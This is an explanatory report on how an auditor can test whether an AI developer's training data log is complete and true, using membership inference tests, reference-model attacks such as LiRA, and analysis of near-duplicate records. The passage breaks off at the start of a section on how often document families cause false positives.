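# Checking whether an AI training data log is complete with membership inference and data attribution

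## What a training data log claims and how it can be wrong

A training data log is a record of the data that a developer used to train a machine learning model. An auditor is anyone who has to decide whether to believe the log, such as a government office or a firm that the developer has hired. The log's contents matter because training data affects what the model can do. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that an auditor can target an examination much better knowing whether the data included texts on writing cyber-exploits, or examples that teach a model to behave safely. The paper also points out that a developer that reports its own data can falsify the report.

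The trained model is a second source of evidence. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and the data leave traces there. Membership inference is the attempt to tell, from a model's behaviour or weights, whether a particular record was in its training data. Data attribution estimates how much each training record contributed to what the model does. This report examines how much of a log an auditor can check with these methods.

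The weekly model is a hypothetical language model that gathers its own training data. Each week it fetches 100,000 web documents, selects and trains on 20,000 of them, and logs one line for each of those 20,000: the address, the time of fetching, the week of training, and a pointer to an archived copy of the text. The archived copy matters because web pages change, and nobody can test a model for a text without having the text. A company develops the model, but no employee reads the documents or the log as they accumulate, so an auditor who doubts the log has to doubt the software as well as the company.

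A log like this is much more detailed than European law requires. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has obliged providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (for older models the deadline is August 2027). The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and by the end of that month had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But under the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), large companies list only the top 10% of scraped domain names and report total size only within very broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Companies do not have to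 list individual works, so a newspaper with 4,000 lines in the weekly model's log might have only one in its summary, and the AI Office will not check work by work what a provider used.

### Omissions and false entries

Anyone who presents a log as complete and true claims that the model trained on everything listed and on nothing else. The log can be wrong because it has false entries, which are data the developer listed but did not use, or omissions, which are data the developer used but did not list. If D* is the data used and D the data listed, false entries are in D but not in D*, and omissions are in D* but not in D. Choi and colleagues define the cheating developer's log as one where D ≠ D*, which covers both errors. It is useful for an auditor to distinguish them because they require very different evidence to find.

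Both kinds of error can happen by accident. If the weekly model's software crashes after a training step but before it writes the matching lines, and then restarts with the next batch, the log omits the documents used in that step. If the software instead writes the lines first, and a filter then discards 300 of the documents as duplicates before training begins, the log contains 300 false entries.

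A developer may deliberately omit data from the log to hide that it trained on pirated novels or private messages. It might also add false entries, such as safety data it never used, to look responsible, or harmless filler, to make the total volume look right after it has removed other entries. Replacing 500 pirated novels in the log with 500 out-of-copyright novels that it never trained on produces both errors and leaves the number of lines unchanged.

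*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, models the developer as a "covert adversary", which may gain by breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This seems about the right assumption for an auditor to make about a company with a reputation to lose. Such a developer needs only to keep the errors in its log too small for the auditor's tests to detect, so the error rates of those tests determine how much it can falsify without being caught.

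### Why omissions are harder to find

An auditor can draw 300 lines at random from a week's log of 20,000 and test each one against the model. If 1% of the lines are false and the test never errs, the chance of finding no false lines is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. A sample of 300 would work about as well on a log a thousand times longer with the same share of false lines.

Omissions offer nothing to sample. They are, by definition, the lines that are not there. An auditor can test for one only with a candidate in hand, meaning a specific record or collection to try against the model. A publisher who suspects that the weekly model took her archive has candidates by the thousand. An auditor with no particular suspicion has the whole web to choose from, along with everything that was never on it, and even a perfect test is useless until somebody decides what to run it on. (The search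 for candidates is a problem in its own right.)

Outside records can reduce the number of documents an auditor has to sample from. If a network operator kept an independent list of what the weekly model fetched, the auditor could sample from the 80,000 documents that the model fetched that week and did not log. If the model had trained on 200 of them, a random sample of 300 would miss all 200 about 47% of the time, even with a perfect test. The operator's list would also omit any data that reached the model by another route, such as on a disk.

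Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) encounter the same asymmetry in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. They propose a public trust that would license training data to commercial developers on condition that the developers use nothing else. To check that a developer used the trust's data, they would plant secret input-and-answer pairs in it, similar to the random strings known as canaries, and then query the finished model for the answers. They concede that it is unclear whether any method of planting meets all their requirements. Even if one does, a developer that trains on both the trust's data and its own private scrape will pass. They therefore treat the absence of other data as a separate problem, and checking it requires far more from the developer. The developer must provide checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) so that the trust can repeat stretches of the training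 and compare the results.

An auditor can check for omissions without suspecting any particular data by testing whether the logged data fully account for the weights, which would leave no room for anything else. The Proof-of-Training-Data protocol of Choi and colleagues takes this approach. Shavit uses the same reasoning when he proposes proving which training runs happened as part of showing that a forbidden run did not. The approach is weakest against small omissions. Choi and colleagues accept that any check using much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a log that differs from the truth in only a few data points. That may be tolerable for an auditor worried about ten million stolen documents, but not for one worried about a single patient's file.

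### Loss and memorisation

Most tests of a single candidate start from the model's loss on it. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss on a document is the average loss over its tokens.

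Suppose the weekly model gives the four tokens of a short headline the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on the training text. After training on this headline, the model might give the four tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the average loss would be 0.52.

An auditor who could see both averages would have good evidence. Usually only the second is available, and 0.52 alone means little, because some texts are more predictable than others. A model will have a low loss on a standard cookie notice even if it never trained on that website, and it may still have a high loss on a page of part numbers that it did train on. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (Joseph and Hoshen, 2026) measured how much the losses on training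 pictures and other pictures overlap in an image generator, where the loss is the model's error in removing noise from a picture. The two distributions overlapped by 45% even at the noise level that best separated them.

Memorisation is the portion of a low loss that comes from having trained on the record itself. The cleanest definition is counterfactual: train many models with the record and many without it, and compare their average performance on it. That is expensive. Choi and colleagues use a cheap substitute,

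M(d, W) = (average loss on a held-out set) − (loss on d),

where d is the record, W the weights, and a held-out set is a collection of records from the same distribution that the developer is known not to have used in training. If held-out web pages average 2.9 and the candidate scores 2.4, its memorisation is 0.5. The subtraction corrects for how good the model is in general. It does not correct for how easy this particular text is, so the cookie notice still comes out looking memorised. Nor does memorisation in this sense imply that the model can recite the text. It is a matter of degree, and the degree is often slight.

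### False positives, power and AUC

The auditor picks a loss threshold, and the test flags every candidate whose loss falls below it as a member (a record that was in the training data). Suppose the auditor has 1,000 held-out pages and 1,000 pages known to be in the weekly model's training data. At a threshold of 2.0, the test flags 10 of the held-out pages and 70 of the members. The false positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged, is therefore 1%, and the power, the share of members correctly flagged, is 7%. The auditor can increase the power by raising the threshold, but this also increases the false positive rate. At 2.5, for example, the counts might be 200 and 600, which gives a false positive rate of 20% and a power of 60%.

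The measured false positive rate is reliable only if the held-out pages resemble the candidates. If the held-out pages all date from a later month, or come from different websites, the auditor has measured the rate for a different kind of page than the candidates.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes results across all thresholds in a single number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, where a lower loss counts as a higher score. For example, if three members have losses of 1.8, 2.4 and 3.1, and three non-members have losses of 2.2, 2.9 and 3.3, the member has the lower loss in six of the nine possible pairs. The AUC is therefore 6/9, or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

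A test can have a good AUC and still be nearly useless at low false positive rates. Joseph and Hoshen tried the plain loss threshold on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The AUC was 0.85, but the power was only 7% at a false positive rate of 1%. The two measures can also rank tests differently. Of two variants of a rival method in the same comparison, one had the better AUC (0.92 against 0.89) but the worse power (26% against 31%).

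An auditor looking for omissions needs a test with high power at a low false positive rate, because the model won't have trained on most of the candidates. Suppose a test has 7% power at a 1% false positive rate, and the auditor runs it on 10,000 candidate pages, 100 of which the weekly model secretly trained on. The test would flag 7 of those 100 pages and 99 of the other 9,900, so only about one in fifteen flagged pages would be a real omission.

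When the auditor uses the same test to check the log's own entries, a false positive lets a false entry through, and low power makes true entries look false. The test would identify about 21 of 300 true entries as training data, and about 3 of 300 invented ones, so the auditor could easily tell an honest log from a wholly fabricated one. But a sample of 300 from a log with 1% false entries would also produce about 21 positives, the same as an honest log. The earlier figure of 19 in 20 assumed a perfect test.

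### What a negative result leaves open

A negative result from a weak membership inference test is almost no evidence that a model didn't train on an article. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the weekly model trained on a certain article, and runs a test with 7% power and a 1% false positive rate. The test returns a negative for 93% of the articles the model trained on and 99% of those it didn't, so a negative lowers the probability only from 50% to 48%. A positive would raise it to about 88%.

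A test can miss data that a model trained on because models forget. Choi and colleagues tracked memorisation during training runs of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available language models. On average, memorisation of a given stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint saved straight after the model had trained on it, then gradually declined. These models are small by current standards, and the rate of forgetting may well differ in large ones. Still, finding no trace of a text now doesn't show that the model never trained on it. An article that the weekly model trained on in March may be undetectable by September. A test may also miss a text because the model trained on a slightly different version from the one the auditor holds.

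A negative result is stronger evidence when the test is more powerful. Joseph and Hoshen also tested a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They subtracted each picture's loss before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller collection) from its loss afterward, which removes most of the difference between easy and hard pictures. On MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, this comparison reached a power of 98.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. A negative from that test would lower a 50% chance that a picture was in the fine-tuning data to about 1.5%. That is real evidence that the picture was excluded, but it applies only to that picture and only to the fine-tuning stage. The method requires a checkpoint from before the training in question, and Joseph and Hoshen call it irrelevant to the original pre-training data. The results on pictures also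 may not carry over to text.

However strong the test is, negative results for a hundred documents can rule out only those hundred. The training data may still include other documents that the auditor did not think to test.

### What the auditor can see

Joseph and Hoshen got a power of only 7% on Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on MS-COCO when they used the plain loss test without an earlier checkpoint for comparison. Better access, such as having that checkpoint, can matter more than a better formula.

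| What the auditor has | Tests that it permits |
|---|---|
| Text output | Giving the model the opening of a candidate to see whether it continues word for word; querying for a planted canary |
| Token probabilities | Membership scores based on loss, for one record or pooled over a whole collection |
| Weights | Tests that use the model's internal activations and gradients (the directions in which a record would push the weights), including influence functions, which estimate a logged record's effect on a given output |
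| Checkpoints | Comparing a candidate's loss before and after a stretch of training |
| Ability to retrain | Reference models trained with and without the candidate; datamodels, which predict behaviour from the choice of training records; repeating the training between two checkpoints |

Researchers often sort these tests into three classes by level of access. In Joseph and Hoshen's version, black-box tests use only the model's outputs, white-box tests use its parameters, activations or gradients, and grey-box tests fall in between, using loss values or intermediate states. The classes don't cover checkpoints or retraining, which are the most valuable kinds of access for checking a log.

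The rows of the table build on one another, except at the bottom. An auditor with enough computing power can train reference models while seeing only the token probabilities of the model under test. To repeat the developer's own training, however, the auditor needs the checkpoints, the logged data in their original order and the training settings.

An auditor who works through the developer's interface also needs to know whether the model behind it is the one the log describes. Chan and colleagues suggest that after checking a set of weights, the auditor should give a hash of them (a short fingerprint computed from their values) to the company that hosts the model. The host would then refuse to run any weights that do not match. They acknowledge that this fails when the developer runs the model on its own hardware. For the weekly model, the host would need a new hash every week.

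Developers have commercial reasons to resist the lower rows of the table. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer trusts the auditor with its data, code and weights, and they leave the protection of those secrets to later work. Given that trust, the auditor could in principle repeat the entire training run from the log and check whether it produces the same model. Choi and colleagues reject this as too expensive, because a government that did it routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The result also wouldn't match exactly, because hardware noise prevents any two training runs from ending with precisely the same weights.

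## Testing one record: how membership scores work and how often they fail

A plain loss threshold misclassifies predictable text as training data, and researchers designed most later tests to correct for this. Some tests use only the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate's tokens and need almost no compute. Others compare the model with reference models, which the auditor trains with and without the candidate, and these can take far more compute than the original training run. Researchers usually call the tests "attacks" because the field grew out of privacy concerns, but an auditor runs them in the same way.

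### Scores from token probabilities

Compression-normalised loss is the candidate's total loss divided by its size in bytes after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program. Repetitive text has a low loss because it is easy to predict, but it also compresses well, so dividing by compressed size offsets some of the effect. Suppose the weekly model has a total loss of 600 on a page of bus times that it never trained on, 1,800 on a news article that it did train on, and 2,400 on a similar article that it didn't. By total loss, the bus times look most like training data. If they compress to 600 bytes and each article compresses to 2,000, the scores are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2, and the article from the training data has the lowest score. But zlib detects only repetition within the text itself, so the division doesn't correct for wording that is predictable because thousands of websites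 carry it, such as a cookie notice.

In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024) proposed a score called Min-K%, which averages the loss over only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The idea is that a new text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, while a text from the training data contains fewer. In the earlier four-token headline example, training lowered the average loss over all four tokens by 0.63. With K set to 50, only the two least likely tokens count, and their average loss fell from 1.84 to 0.80, a drop of 1.04. The larger drop helps only if Min-K% doesn't increase the spread of scores among unrelated texts by just as much.

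Min-K%++ also takes account of what else the model might have predicted. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, describe it as a change from absolute to relative token probabilities. The score at position t is

s = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where p(x) is the probability that the model gave to the token actually there, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log p over every token that could have come there, weighted by their probabilities. The test then averages the lowest K% of these scores, and a higher average suggests a member.

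Suppose that at two positions the model gives the actual word a probability of 0.25, so the loss is 1.39 both times. At the first position, the remaining 0.75 goes to a single other word, and s is −1.73. At the second, it is spread evenly over 75 other words, and s is +1.73. A loss threshold treats the two positions alike, but Min-K%++ counts the second as much stronger evidence of training because the actual word there was far more probable than any other.

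An auditor wants to know the loss this model would have had on the candidate if the candidate had not been in its training data. All these scores come from a single model, so they can only approximate that loss.

### The likelihood ratio attack

Reference models allow the auditor to estimate that loss directly. The best-known method is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. The auditor starts with a pool of records that includes the candidate, and trains many reference models with the same architecture and settings as the model under test, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the reference models will therefore have trained on the candidate. The auditor measures every reference model's loss on it, then fits one normal curve to the losses of the models that trained on the candidate and another to the losses of those that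 didn't. The score is the height of the first curve divided by the height of the second, at the loss of the model under test:

Λ(x) = p_IN(ℓ(x)) / p_OUT(ℓ(x)),

where x is the candidate, ℓ(x) is the tested model's loss on it, and p_IN and p_OUT are the two curves.

For example, suppose the losses average 2.0 among reference models that trained on a page and 2.3 among those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the weekly model's loss on the page is 2.05, it is 0.25 standard deviations above the first average and 1.25 below the second. The heights of the two curves at that loss are proportional to e^(−0.25²/2), or 0.97, and e^(−1.25²/2), or 0.46. The ratio is about 2.1, so this loss is about twice as likely if the model trained on the page than if it didn't.

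The auditor's conclusion should also depend on how likely the page was to be in the training data before the test. If the page is listed in the log and the auditor already thinks the entry is 90% likely to be true, the result raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1, or 95%. If the page is not listed and had a 1% chance of having been in the training data, the same result raises that chance to only about 2%. Raising it to 50% would require a loss of about 1.54, and only about one member in a hundred would score that low.

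The test also gives only weak evidence that an entry is false. If the weekly model's loss on the logged page were 2.3, the average for models that never trained on that page, the ratio would be about 0.32. An auditor who was 90% sure the entry was true before the test would still be about 75% sure afterward.

LiRA is also more practical for testing log entries than for finding omissions. The auditor can put the whole log into the pool and test every entry with one set of reference models. If a suspicious document turns up later, none of those models will have trained on it. The auditor can then train more models that include it, or use a weaker "offline" version of LiRA, which uses only reference models that did not train on the document and measures how unusually low the audited model's loss on it is compared with theirs.

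### Why early results looked better than they were

Shi and colleagues also published WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia text for testing membership inference on language models. It counts articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. A model released between those dates probably trained on Wikipedia but could not have trained on articles written after its release, so the labels are mostly right. But the two groups differ in more than membership, because the newer articles cover different events and use different words.

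*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how much this matters with "blind" tests, which never use the model. One looks for dates in the text, another counts words, and a third picks out rare words that occur mainly in one group. On WikiMIA, the word-count classifier identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this was far better than any proposed membership test had done on the same collection.

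The classifier's success means that we can't tell from the membership tests' scores on WikiMIA whether they detected membership, because a low loss on an older article might come from its age. Das and colleagues conclude that the published tests "cannot be relied on" for purposes such as detecting copyright violations. High scores on data split by date were common. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) lists several papers that reported AUCs of about 0.8 using a model's training cutoff date to separate members from non-members.

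Data cleaning can also spoil a comparison by making members and non-members differ. MIMIR, another widely used benchmark, takes its non-members from a portion of a dataset that the developers had held out from training, and removes any that overlap too much with the training data. Wang and colleagues point out that this cleaning compares held-out documents only with training documents. If both copies of a rare document fall in the training portion, deduplication leaves one of them, but if both fall in the held-out portion, both survive. They cite a finding by Meeus and colleagues that a word-count classifier could reach an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of these splits.

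An auditor of the weekly model could easily make a similar mistake by using the 80,000 documents that the model fetches and rejects each week as a held-out set. The model selected the other 20,000 for some reason, perhaps because they were longer or better written. If well-written pages also have lower losses, a test would appear to distinguish members from non-members even if training had left no trace.

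The same error could lead to a false accusation if, for instance, a publisher's archive dates from 2015 and the auditor sets the loss threshold using held-out pages from 2026. The auditor can guard against this by training a blind classifier on the candidates and the held-out pages before using the model. If the classifier can separate the two sets, the auditor needs a better held-out set.

### Results when members and non-members match

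Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) gave the first major warning about these tests in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*. They ran existing tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. In most settings the tests barely beat random guessing. But a test could appear to succeed when members and non-members came from the same kind of source but different periods.

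The held-out portion of the Pile had the flaws that deduplication creates, so those results left room for doubt. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by taking both members and non-members from the training data. The developers of the Pythia models trained them for 143,000 steps on a deduplicated version of the Pile, in random order, and published both the order and the checkpoints. Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000, just before the end of the first pass through the data. They counted the records the model had trained on by then as members and the records it had not yet reached as non-members. Since the order was random, the text of the two groups should not differ systematically.

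They checked this by training four kinds of blind classifier on the text, and the best AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505. They then ran six membership tests on five sizes of Pythia. These included the scores described above, MoPe, which adds noise to the weights and measures how much the loss changes, and ReCaLL, which measures how the loss changes when other text precedes the candidate. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models.

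| Test | AUC, 70M parameters | AUC, 2.8B parameters | Power at 1% false positives, 70M | Power at 1% false positives, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.506 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Compression-normalised loss | 0.499 | 0.499 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Min-K% | 0.500 | 0.489 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.496 | 0.489 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MoPe | 0.487 | 0.493 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| ReCaLL | 0.490 | 0.498 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

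None of the AUCs, at these sizes or the three in between, was significantly above 0.5. The highest power was MoPe's 2.5% on the smallest model, and it disappeared on the largest. A test with 1% power at a 1% false positive rate flags members and non-members equally often, so its result should not change an auditor's belief about whether a record was in the training data, whether that record is a log entry or a candidate omission.

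The standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment could not rule out a true AUC of, say, 0.52. An AUC that low would be useless for judging one page, but it might matter to an auditor who could pool scores from many thousands of pages.

This result has other limits. The training text was almost entirely English web data, and Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. They note that earlier work found tests more successful on some parts of the Pile, particularly GitHub code. They also left out attacks that need many reference models, because of the cost. An auditor copying their method would need to know the order of the model's training data. For the weekly model, that order comes from the log, so the auditor would be relying on the log to measure how well the test of the log works.

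### What reference models add

*TDDBench* (Zhu, Yang and Lian, 2025) compared 21 methods on images, tabular data and text, and found that methods with reference models usually did best. Many of the methods did poorly on anything except images. The comparison used WikiMIA for the pretraining data of large language models, so those results have the date problem.

Hayes and colleagues ran the most thorough test of reference models on language models, to find out whether the near-chance results came from weak attacks or from the models themselves. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages from the public C4 collection. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool of pages, so members and non-members had the same distribution. Most of the attacks used 128 reference models.

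They first tried LiRA on models trained in the ordinary way, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. The AUC was 0.699 for the model with 85 million parameters, 0.689 for 302 million, 0.547 for 489 million, 0.654 for 604 million and 0.553 for 1 billion. It did not rise or fall steadily with size, and it is sensitive to how training goes. A model with 140 million parameters gave 0.683 in one experiment and 0.573 after one pass in another, which used a quite different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

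If every record behaved like the page in the worked example above, with average losses of 2.0 and 2.3, the AUC would be about 0.86. For the AUC to be only 0.7, the gap between the averages would have to shrink from 0.3 to about 0.15, and the power at a 1% false positive rate would then be only about 6%. Real records vary, and a few will be much easier to identify than this, but the calculation gives an idea of how little an auditor can expect to learn from a typical record.

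Repetition helped more than size did. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on a full dataset, LiRA reached an AUC of 0.620. When they trained the same design twice on half the dataset, keeping the total amount of text the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. With the 140-million-parameter model from the second experiment, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Log entries are therefore easier to check if the developer repeated the data, and a developer could make an omission harder to detect by using the omitted data only once.

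The main obstacle is the computing power required. Each reference model needs its own training run, so an attack with 128 of them takes roughly 128 times the computing power used to train the model under test. Choi and colleagues had already rejected repeating the developer's run even once as too expensive. Using fewer reference models weakens the test. With only four, LiRA's AUC on the 140-million-parameter model was 0.594, against 0.678 with 64. A rival method called RMIA, which also compares the candidate with a large set of other texts, did better with four (0.643) but worse with 64 (0.658). Going from 128 models to 256 improved LiRA by only 0.2%, so it appears that adding more would not have made it much stronger.

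AUC also doesn't show how much any single result depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 records, changing only the random seed, which controls the order of the data. When they ran the same attack on every copy, the AUC barely changed, at 0.752 ± 0.007. But at a false positive rate of 2%, about 18% of the members had results split so evenly between positive and negative across the copies that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses.

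They argue that even a correct positive for such a record isn't reliable knowledge about it. This seems a little too harsh for an auditor's purposes. Only about 0.03% of non-members had results as evenly divided, so a positive is still evidence of membership. The instability is a bigger problem for negatives, because the same record might have tested positive if the developer had shuffled the data differently.

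### Why a single record leaves so little trace

The loss-based tests depend on a gap between the losses of members and non-members. On average, that gap is the difference between the model's loss on its training data and its loss on new text from the same source (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*). A small model that makes many passes through a small dataset can fit its training data much better than new text, which makes the gap large. A language model that makes one pass through an enormous dataset has little opportunity to do this, because training on each page adjusts the weights only once, and adjustments for millions of other pages follow.

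*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, gives the same two reasons why tests on pretraining data fail: developers typically use each record only once, and the size and variety of the data dilute any one record's influence. If the weekly model trains on 20,000 documents a week for fifty weeks, each document is one in a million. Commercial models train on far more. Language is also repetitive, so a page the model never trained on may share much of its wording with pages it did train on.

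Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, measured the dilution directly, though in models that match images with captions. When Gomez enlarged only the training set, the AUC of one test based on how well an image matches its caption fell from 94% to 51%. For tests of this kind, Gomez also derived an upper limit on the average gap between members and non-members. The limit is proportional to T/N, where T is the number of passes through the data and N is the number of records, so doubling the dataset halves the limit for a fixed T.

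The formula does not apply exactly to language models, which train differently and need different scores. But when Hayes and colleagues halved the data for the 44-million-parameter model and doubled the passes, T/N quadrupled and the AUC rose, which is the direction the formula predicts.

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning data. Du and colleagues report that membership inference works much better there because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and developers often go through them several times. An auditor may therefore be able to check one section of a log record by record with some success, such as 5,000 examples of safe behaviour that the developer used three times at the end of training, even if the same test is almost useless for the log's billions of pretraining entries.

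### Newer methods that claim better results

Ke and colleagues published one of the most recent attempts in September 2026. Their score, Energy Transfer Detection, subtracts a multiple of the model's entropy at each position from the token's loss. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. For the two example words with a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 0.56 where the model had one strong alternative and 3.80 where it had 75 weak ones. Subtracting the full entropy gives scores of 0.82 and −2.41, and the lower score is the stronger sign of membership. Min-K%++ makes the same comparison but also divides by the standard deviation. Ke and colleagues also count each distinct token only the first time it appears in the text, because later appearances are easier to predict.

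The paper reports improvements over earlier methods of up to 3.5% in average AUC and 5.1% in average power at a 5% false positive rate. Its main comparison uses WikiMIA and StackMIAsub, a collection of posts from question-and-answer websites. Both separate members from non-members by date, which breaks the mathematical argument's assumption that the two groups come from the same distribution. The improvement may be real, but results on these collections cannot show whether the score is better at detecting training or at detecting a text's age.

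Hallinan and colleagues have a method that needs only a model's text output. They give the model the opening of a candidate text, collect many continuations, and measure how much of the true ending appears in them. On WikiMIA, the AUC reached about 0.64 for versions of GPT-3.5. They acknowledge the date problem and explain that few other collections work for models with undisclosed training data. They also made a harder collection that pairs old and new versions of the same Wikipedia article. This removes most of the difference in topic, but the non-members are still more recent.

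The highest figure comes from Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026). *Pop Quiz Attack* reports an average AUC of 0.873 over six language models, including GPT-4o. The attack uses GPT-4 to turn each candidate into four multiple-choice questions, and classifies the candidate as a member if the model under test answers at least two correctly. The members and non-members came from an even split of each dataset, so differences in date are unlikely to explain the result. But Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on the member half. The result is therefore evidence about fine-tuning data, where simpler tests also have some success, and doesn't show how well the quiz would work on a page that appeared once in a model's pretraining data. The rule is also lenient, because with four options per question, as in their published example, a model that guessed at random would get at least two right about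 26% of the time.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) presents another method for fine-tuned models. Chen, Du and colleagues argue that averaging losses over a whole document dilutes small traces of memorisation, so their method compares losses within short stretches of text.

Gomez found that every published test fell to an AUC of about 51% on CLIP when members and non-members came from the same distribution. Gomez then proposed a gradient-based test and claimed that it beat the others without relying on differences between the two groups. The test requires access to the model's weights, and it has not yet shown the same advantage on a language model's pretraining text.

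## What counts as the same record

Suppose the weekly model's log lists a news agency's story about a ferry accident, fetched from the website of a newspaper, the Courier. The auditor has the version from another paper, the Herald, which ran the story with a new headline, a few changed words and a shorter ending. The auditor tests the Herald's version, gets a positive result, and finds no line for that version in the log. Whether this shows an omission depends on whether the two versions count as the same record.

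A similar question arose after The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, giving examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the text seemed to come from years-old articles that had spread to many third-party websites. According to Fortune (2024), a lawyer for the Times answered that OpenAI had conceded using the paper's work. Both sides could be right, because a log could accurately list only a third-party copy even though the article is still the Times's work.

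### Exact records, families and rewordings

Exact membership means that the candidate itself was in the training data, token for token. By this standard the Herald's version is a separate record, and the log has an omission if the model trained on it. (If both papers had printed identical text, no test of the model could tell them apart, because the model trains on the text and not on the address.)

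Family membership means that the training data included the candidate or a text that largely overlaps with it. A common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, here the number of distinct five-token sequences that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. A 256-token passage has 252 such sequences, and changing one token in the middle alters five of them. A copy with five scattered changes shares 227 sequences out of 277, a similarity of 0.82. With sixteen scattered changes, the similarity is 0.52. If the auditor sets the cutoff at 0.5 and the similarity between the two newspapers' versions is above it, the Courier's line in the log covers both.

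The broadest standard is exposure to the same content in any words. A rival reporter's own account of the accident would then cover the Herald's version too, and hardly any news story would count as an omission. Searching a log for such accounts would also be difficult. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for reworded versions of test problems in training data and found them "sparse and difficult to find".

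If only these two newspapers carried the story, and the log lists only the Courier's version, there are four possibilities:

| What the model trained on | Log judged by exact record | Log judged by family |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version | False entry | False entry |
| Only the Herald's | False entry and omission | Correct |
| Only the Courier's | Correct | Correct |
| Both | Omission | Correct |

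A positive result for the Herald's version shows an omission only if the auditor can rule out the third row. If the log listed neither version, evidence that the model trained on either one would be enough to show an omission, although it wouldn't show which text was missing.

### The four-world audit

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these four possibilities "worlds". E = 1 if the exact record was in the training data, and F = 1 if at least one non-identical member of its family was. Each world is written as H with the values of E and F as subscripts. If the exact record is the Herald's version, the model trained on neither text in H₀₀, only the Herald's in H₁₀, only the Courier's in H₀₁, and both in H₁₁.

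A standard membership test compares H₁₀ (trained on the exact record but not its relatives) with H₀₀ (trained on neither), because none of its reference models trains on the candidate's relatives. But if the Courier's line in the log is true, the weekly model is in H₀₁ (trained on the relatives only) or H₁₁ (trained on both), and the auditor needs to determine which. Comparing H₀₁ with H₀₀ would instead test whether the relatives leave a trace when the exact record is absent.

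Liu and colleagues prove that setting the threshold in the clean world, H₀₀, doesn't limit the false positive rate for exact membership. Let A be the set of scores that the test counts as positive, and let α be the false positive rate that the auditor wants. The calibration ensures that P₀₀(A), the chance of a positive in H₀₀, is at most α. But the exact record is also absent in H₀₁, so the worst-case false positive rate is

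max{P₀₀(A), P₀₁(A)}.

The calibration puts no limit on P₀₁(A), which could be as high as 1. If a share π of the absent candidates have relatives in the training data, the overall false positive rate is

(1 − π)P₀₀(A) + πP₀₁(A).

For example, suppose the test is positive for 1% of absent candidates without relatives in the training data and for all absent candidates with them. If 10% of absent candidates have relatives, the false positive rate is about 11%. The proof applies to any score, including LiRA's likelihood ratio, but it doesn't establish how high P₀₁(A) is in practice.

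### How often families cause false positives

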